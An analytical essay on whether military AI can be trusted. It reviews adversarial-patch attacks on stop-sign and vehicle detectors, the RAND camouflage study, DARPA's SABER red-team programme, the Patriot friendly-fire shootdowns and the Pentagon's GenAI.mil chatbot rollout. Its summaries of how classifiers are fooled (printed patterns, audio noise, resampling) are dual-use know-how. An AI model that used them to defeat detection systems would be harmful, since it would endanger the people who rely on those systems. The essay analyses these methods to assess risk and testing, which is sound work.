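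These high success rates show that an attack can still work with a real camera and a moving car. But the researchers had complete knowledge of the classifiers and cropped each image by hand so that the sign filled it. When they cropped the images more randomly, the success rates fell to 70% and 60%.

A car has to find the sign in a whole street scene before it can read it. Programs that do this are called detectors, and Lu and colleagues reported in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) that the stickers did not fool the standard ones. Eykholt and colleagues soon reported that an improved version of their method could fool a detector, but they had not shown how a complete car would respond when it could also use maps, other sensors and its record of earlier frames.

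Like Breaking Defense, the academic review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) overstated the result. It reported that the sign could confuse "an autonomous vehicle from any distance and viewpoint".

*Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) identifies two practical problems with attacks of this kind. The attacker has to alter every object separately, and people can see the alteration. Altering each object is less of an obstacle for an army, which owns the vehicles it wants to disguise and already paints them. The visibility of the alteration matters only if a person looks at the picture, and armies want AI partly because they have too many pictures for people to review.

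### Two contests that were something else

The article also described a battle of "AI versus AI", with two examples that don't really fit. One was DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge, which it dated to "last year" and presented as a search for weak points in an enemy's AI. In the final, held in 2016, automated systems looked for flaws in ordinary software, repaired their own copies and attacked their rivals'. The flaws were conventional bugs that a programmer can find and correct, whereas an adversarial example can fool a classifier that has no bug, like the one in the worked example, which does exactly what its formula specifies.

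The other example was the generative adversarial network. Matt Turek, a deputy office director at DARPA, explains the method in CSIS's *The DARPA Perspective on AI and Autonomy at the DOD* (2024). One neural network generates fake data, such as pictures, while another tries to tell the fakes from real data. Both learn from the contest, and the usual aim is a generator that makes convincing fakes. "Adversarial" refers to this contest, which is part of one developer's training procedure. In an attack like the one on the stop sign, the target has finished learning and the attacker looks for an input it gets wrong. A generator could help produce such inputs, or a realistic decoy, but training it this way isn't itself an attack on anybody's system.

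Turek also described DARPA's work on defences in a programme called Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception. Its researchers, some of them working with Google, built defensive algorithms and released open-source tools, which DARPA passed to the Pentagon's AI office.

### A Jeep in the desert

The RAND study is the best counter-evidence to the 2019 article. Zhang and colleagues concluded that attacks meant to hide objects posed less risk to the Pentagon than academic research implied. They imagined an American system that searches for a valuable enemy vehicle with cameras, radar and intercepted signals, and then tried to hide the vehicle from it.

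For the camera test, they drove a Jeep around a remote property while a drone filmed it from up to 400 feet. They had designed patterns to fool three detection programs, with full knowledge of each program. When they added the patterns to images digitally, detection fell to nearly zero. When they printed the patterns and put them on the Jeep or on the ground, the patterns could stop a program from locating the Jeep correctly at lower heights, but the effect disappeared above roughly 100 feet because the camera could no longer make them out.

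A surveillance aircraft may be far higher and many miles away. The researchers estimated that an enemy would need patterns at least the size of football fields, which rules out hiding anything that moves. They added that even if a pattern worked in 99% of video frames, the AI would still identify the vehicle about once every 3.3 seconds at 30 frames a second. They acknowledge in a note that this calculation assumes errors in successive frames are independent. But successive frames look almost the same, so the failures would probably cluster, and a pattern might hide the vehicle for much longer.

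Simple tricks sometimes worked better than sophisticated ones. Software that identified speakers from recordings of Mandarin was right 82% of the time. A sophisticated attack designed for speech recognition lowered its accuracy to 70%, ordinary static to 56%, and a slight reduction in the recording's sampling rate to 32%. The researchers also failed to reproduce some published attacks and suspected the original results were cherry-picked.

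They were more concerned about audio attacks, where newer methods needed less knowledge of the target and had begun to work over the air. They left out decoys, which an enemy can use to flood the system with false targets and exhaust the people who check its findings. The study therefore doesn't settle how dangerous a modern version of Freedberg's inflatable tank would be.

The study is also about four years old. Its argument about distance applies best to long-range surveillance. A small attack drone flies up to its target, so it passes through the range at which the patterns had some effect. A pattern that works only in the last hundred feet could still save the vehicle.

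### Testing in the field

In 2025 DARPA started Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), a programme to test such attacks on real machines. DARPA's *SABER* page states that these attacks "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings", so the risks to AI on the battlefield "remain largely unknown". DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) explains that researchers had mostly worked in laboratories, where they controlled the data and had access to the AI's inner workings.

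SABER, managed by Army Lieutenant Colonel Nathaniel Bastian, is meant to build a red team, a group authorised to attack American systems as an enemy would. In *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, Bastian (2025) planned nine months of exercises against a self-driving ground vehicle, then nine against a drone. The team may combine physical objects, hacking, electronic warfare and attacks on the AI itself, as long as the effect is on the AI. Kramer and Shaneman had a similar approach in mind in 2019. In *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, Bastian told SIGNAL Media that earlier work had been "overly focused on the model", when an enemy can also attack the surroundings, the sensors and the data links.

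His presentation scores the red team with a formula:

R = 1 / (θₚP + θₜT + θ꜀C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance, T and C are the time and cost of preparing the attack on a common scale, and the θ are weights that add up to one. If an attack halves the vehicle's speed, P is 0.5. With T at 0.4, C at 0.3 and equal weights, R is 2.5. Cutting C to 0.1 raises R to 3. That is the 20% improvement Bastian set for the third of four experiments, but the attack slows the vehicle no more than before. A rising score could therefore mean cheaper attacks rather than more harmful ones, so readers of any future results will need to see P, T and C separately.

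SABER's rules are more realistic than those of the stop-sign experiment. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), the red team must consider effects on several sensors, and the organisers will vary how much it knows about its target. The programme excludes language models and work on improving the defences.

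News since then has been about contracts, and no test results appear to be public. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* reported in February 2026 that BAE Systems had won $3.9 million of the work. The software company Kitware announced a $4 million contract to lead development of physical attacks. If work began around the time of the BAE report, the ground-vehicle exercises would still be under way in December 2026 and the drone exercises would not have started.

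SABER is a Secret programme, and DARPA must approve anything its researchers want to publish, so the public may not learn much even when they finish. Silence could mean that the attacks failed or that they worked too well to publish. Meanwhile, DARPA has held the final experiment of RACER, its programme for fast self-driving off-road vehicles, and describes the technology as ready to leave the research stage.

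## What did Freedberg conclude about trusting AI in combat?

In *Learning To Trust Artificial Intelligence (Sometimes)*, which ended his "artificial stupidity" series in Breaking Defense in July 2017, Freedberg argued that people can trust AI too little as well as too much. If software is too opaque or unpredictable, users will switch it off and do the job by hand. But nobody can respond to a cyberattack by hand in microseconds, or direct the defence against a massive missile strike in real time. With Russia and China investing in AI, he wrote, "deactivating our own AI may amount to unilateral disarmament".

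Freedberg therefore treated fragility as a reason to limit and redesign AI rather than abandon it, because the alternative was often a person who would be too slow. This argument is good for missile defence but weaker for jobs where a person has an hour to think, such as studying satellite photographs. It also assumes that the AI works, since an army loses little by switching off a system that its enemy can fool at will.

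### The price of trust

Robert Work, then the outgoing deputy defense secretary and the father of the Third Offset, told the Johns Hopkins conference that learning machines would give more commanders *coup d'oeil*, the ability to grasp a battlefield at a glance. He imagined software that could warn a four-star commander that a plan had a 99% chance of failing, which few captains would dare to do. Such a figure is useful only if it is accurate, and the Air Force's targeting program had given inaccurate confidence estimates. Work wanted intensive operational testing first, to show that machines "will do exactly what you expect them to, reliably and repeatedly".

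Two of Freedberg's other sources had sacrificed some performance for trust. Jason Matheny, who directed IARPA, had run a contest for intelligence analysis software that barred any program that couldn't explain its reasoning in plain English. The researchers spent about half their effort meeting this rule, which irritated them. In most cases they had to replace the best neural networks with kernel-based methods, which score a new case by how closely it resembles stored examples. Matheny estimated that performance fell by 20 to 30%, "but these tools were actually adopted".

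That tradeoff can be worthwhile. If a tool's value is roughly its performance multiplied by how often analysts use it, a tool that performs 25% worse is still more valuable when analysts would use the better one less than three quarters as often. But Matheny gave no usage figures and didn't specify which measure of performance had fallen. Adoption also doesn't prove that analysts caught the tools' mistakes, because a clear explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing.

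Igor Cherepinsky, who ran the autonomy programmes at the helicopter maker Sikorsky, set a stricter standard. He wanted the company's automated flight system to fail no more than once in a billion flight hours, "the same probability as the wing falling off". Ordinary autopilots are allowed to fail far more often, on the assumption that a pilot will take over.

Test flights alone can't demonstrate such a rate. If failures come at random at a rate of λ per hour, the chance of flying T hours without one is e^(−λT). To be 95% sure that λ is below one in a billion, Sikorsky would need about three billion hours without a failure, and 1,000 helicopters flying day and night would take over 340 years to log them. Engineers have to argue from the software's design instead, and Cherepinsky thought they couldn't do this for machine learning, which "cannot be verified and certified". He used machine learning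 in Sikorsky's flying laboratory but kept it out of the product.

Freedberg attributed the choice to the repeatability of conventional software, but many trained networks are repeatable too. The harder problem is that engineers can't read a network's millions of numbers the way they read code. Even a certified failure rate is based on the assumption that failures occur at random, but an enemy looks for the conditions that cause them.

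### How Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft

In *Fumbling The Handoff From AI To Human Control*, published in Breaking Defense in June 2017, Freedberg argued that having a person watch the machine often fails as a safeguard, because people can't switch quickly enough from monitoring a computer to directing it. His main example was the Patriot air defence system in the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

Freedberg drew on *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), an account by an Army psychologist who had worked with the Patriot missile system for more than 35 years. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. The automatic mode's logic came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where almost everything on the radar would be hostile. Patriot, however, covers lower altitudes,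 where there are many friendly aircraft.

On the night of 22 March 2003, a Patriot crew in Kuwait was watching for Iraqi missiles. Its communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so it could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery. As a British Tornado descended towards its base, the Patriot software classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile (a weapon that homes in on radar) heading straight for the crew. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) attributes the error to very broad classification rules, written to cover anti-radiation missiles from all over the world.

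The battery then sent an electronic request for identification. The Tornado's encrypted transponder did not respond, most likely because of a power failure that the cockpit did not display, and the battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler, unencrypted system. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide. They had been trained to engage early and trust the system, so they fired, killing both airmen. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

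Freedberg described the batteries as firing automatically unless a human overrode them. But the British report describes a crew that chose to launch, and DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports the American investigation's finding that the crew fired in self-defence. Freedberg also left out the failed transponder. These details strengthen his case against relying on human supervision, because the person who decided to fire got almost all their information from the system that had misclassified the plane.

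The Army then put its launchers on standby, so the software could track targets but could not fire until someone reactivated a launcher. On 2 April, according to Hawley, radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only meant to prepare, but the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for the nonexistent missile, found a Navy F-18 and destroyed it, killing Lieutenant Nathan White.

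According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, Central Command instead reported in its summary that the battery mistook the jet itself for a missile. The system would need better filtering of interference if Hawley is right, and better identification of aircraft if Central Command is.

Patriot units fired on eleven targets during the war, nine of them real ballistic missiles. The other two were the friendly aircraft, an 18% error rate that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 coalition flights, so Patriot did not fire on 99.995% of them. When friendly flights outnumber enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one, even a tiny error rate per flight makes a large share of the shots wrong. The board wanted operators to have more control.

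After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley writes that this effectively took Patriot out of the fight, because permission would often come too late to stop a ballistic missile. Luckily, no more ballistic missiles came. This was a real case of the disarmament Freedberg warned about, though he didn't mention it.

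### The illusion of human judgment

Freedberg's other two cases were civilian. In 2009 the airspeed sensors on Air France 447 froze. Without their data, the autopilot handed control to a startled crew. The junior pilot kept pulling back on the stick until the aircraft stalled, and 228 people died. In the 2016 Tesla crash, the car's software failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky and did not hand over control. The driver, who had come to rely on the software, did not brake.

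When Freedberg wrote, one American regulator had cleared Tesla and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) was still investigating. The NTSB later blamed the truck driver for failing to give way and the Tesla driver for not paying attention. It also found that the car's design had contributed to the crash by letting the Tesla driver disengage from driving for so long.

Scharre, who had suggested all three cases to Freedberg, said of the Tesla that if the person in the loop is complacent, "You have the illusion of human judgment." Freedberg also applied the phrase to Patriot. Hawley had made the similar point that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated.

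Freedberg's sources proposed interdependence as the remedy. Matt Johnson, a Navy pilot turned AI researcher, wanted a system "that works with me" rather than one that works without him. In Cherepinsky's helicopter, the computer is always on. It checks the controls against safe limits while the pilot flies and may offer to take over some tasks. When the computer is flying, it hands a task back only once the pilot is ready.

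This could have made the handover on Air France 447 less sudden, although a computer without airspeed data can't delay a handover for long. It would have helped less with the crew that shot down the Tornado, who already controlled the decision but needed an independent source of information about the aircraft.

*Machine Failing* (2024) puts more weight than Hawley on how the Army and its contractors developed the software as a cause of the Patriot shootdowns. Hawley calls the shootdowns "normal accidents", meaning that unexpected interactions make some failures inevitable in a system like this. The two explanations overlap, since Hawley also criticises the Pentagon for finalising requirements before soldiers have used a system. But if development is the main cause, more operator training comes too late to fix the problem.

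These accidents show what can happen after a false identification. A crew with a minute to decide and orders to trust the screen will probably accept the error, whether it came from a fault or from an enemy. The shootdowns don't show how easily poisoned data or a painted pattern could fool a trained classifier, because none was an enemy attack and Patriot's software followed engagement rules that people had written.

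The accident rate is a poor guide to the risk of deliberate deception. The wrong conditions arose by chance twice in 41,000 flights, but an enemy who knew the classification rules could create them on purpose. As Gizmodo reported, Scharre had warned in 2016 that autonomous weapons were vulnerable to spoofing and that many of the same type could fail at once.

### Soldiers who kept interrupting their robots

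In 2020 Freedberg reported on the opposite problem in *Let Your Robots Off The Leash*, a Breaking Defense article about a DARPA-Army programme that simulated a company of 200 to 300 soldiers with swarms of robots. The robots could find and attack targets by themselves, but an expert on the programme said "the humans constantly want to interrupt them".

Waiting for human approval makes a robot slower than an enemy robot that doesn't wait. It also requires a connection good enough to send pictures or video, and the enemy will try to jam that connection. Freedberg thought the most insidious drawback was that soldiers who direct every move limit the robots to tactics people can think of. Software that practises over thousands or millions of games sometimes finds better tactics.

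An industry scientist complained of "an over-emphasis on explainability", a quality Matheny valued highly. Freedberg had some sympathy with the complaint, and compared the demand for explainability to asking a police dog to follow only scents that a human can smell. He concluded that if the experts were right, future soldiers might have to turn off their instincts and trust the computer.

He also noted that AI could do all this only in a "radically simplified" simulation. His article gives no win rates and mentions no attempt to deceive the robots. Smithsonian Magazine, retelling his story, wrote that closely supervised units lost to those with less human involvement, but Freedberg had quoted a prediction that "we're going to lose". If simulated robots recognise targets more reliably than real ones, every human interruption looks like a waste of time, even though some would prevent mistakes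 in the field.

Freedberg also reported a general's advice to let troops lose to AI in training exercises, to show them its power. That would lead some soldiers who trust AI too little to trust it more. Hawley wanted crews to practise on hard cases as well, so that they learn when to check the system.

### Insiders as sources

Most of the people Freedberg quoted had a stake in military AI. Work had founded the strategy that depended on it, and Cherepinsky was developing the helicopter he described as a solution. The people who discussed the robot experiments were anonymous because the Army made that a condition of letting reporters in. Scharre, who suggested the accidents as examples, had also written the preface to Hawley's paper, which his own think tank published. The British and American reports on Patriot had been public for more than a decade and would have given Freedberg a more independent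 check. None of his sources in these articles argued for abandoning any particular use of AI.

Freedberg's access also got him admissions that outsiders rarely hear. Matheny volunteered how much performance he had lost, and Cherepinsky said that machine learning was not ready for his own company's product. Both statements are more believable because they were inconvenient for the speaker. Freedberg's articles are good evidence of what insiders believed and chose, but weaker evidence of how well their systems worked.

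### Has use run ahead of testing?

The Pentagon now seems to have little trouble persuading people to use AI. In December 2025 it launched GenAI.mil, a website that gives its staff commercial chatbots. Breaking Defense's *ChatGPT will be available to 3 million military users on GenAI.mil* put the number of users at 1.1 million two months later. By September 2026, according to Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*, 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had tried it and about half a million used it nearly every day. Early in 2025 only about 80,000 had been using generative AI. (The headline of Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, published a day later, doesn't fit that total, so the numbers are rough.)

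Graham also reports that the Pentagon's top AI officer answered calls to slow AI development by saying "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach". Freedberg had used the phrase to make a narrower point about switching off AI that the military already had.

Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, describes automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine even when other evidence contradicts it. She argues that putting a person in front of the machine creates a false sense of security. Human control can also add danger. For example, Navy F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch because the computer controls the aircraft more safely. Kahn wants better testing and training, with adoption "neither too slow nor too careless", which is close to Freedberg's position.

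Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, repeats the argument that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people stop checking it. For example, if a tool is wrong 10% of the time and its wary users catch nine in ten errors, 1% of its answers are uncaught errors. If another tool is wrong only 2% of the time but its users catch just one in ten errors, that figure rises to 1.8%.

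Pfaff also doubts that Work's kind of testing suits every system. Testers can check whether a classifier identified a vehicle correctly, but it's harder to judge a plan or a forecast of the enemy's intentions, such as the 99% warning from Work's machine. A good plan can fail, and a bad one can succeed by luck. Pfaff proposes that commanders repeatedly assess how well people and software together understand a changing situation, but he doesn't test this approach in his article.

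Chatbots add another difficulty, which is that people may credit them with human thoughts. Freedberg raised this worry about humanlike AI in 2017, when the robot maker David Hanson told him that such AI would be more useful and safer. Freedberg compared making AI humanlike to putting lipstick on a squid. Craig Martell, a former Pentagon AI chief, later told Breaking Defense readers he feared that ChatGPT speaks so fluently "you believe it even when it's wrong".

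Tucker (2026) reports in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* that the Pentagon approved ChatGPT for unclassified work after months of security testing. Security testing usually checks whether a system leaks data or lets intruders in. Work wanted to know whether a system does its job reliably in use, and Swanson was still asking in 2024 how to test that. The Pentagon's AI chief called in September for models that are "fit for purpose", citing a shortage of computing power.

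Public evidence suggests that the military is using these models before completing the testing Freedberg's sources wanted, although classified tests may exist. This may be acceptable for office work, where someone can correct a bad memo and a chatbot doesn't need to be as reliable as a helicopter's flight controls. But Harper reports plans to put the models on secret and top-secret networks, where staff could use them to plan operations, and SABER's field tests exclude language models.
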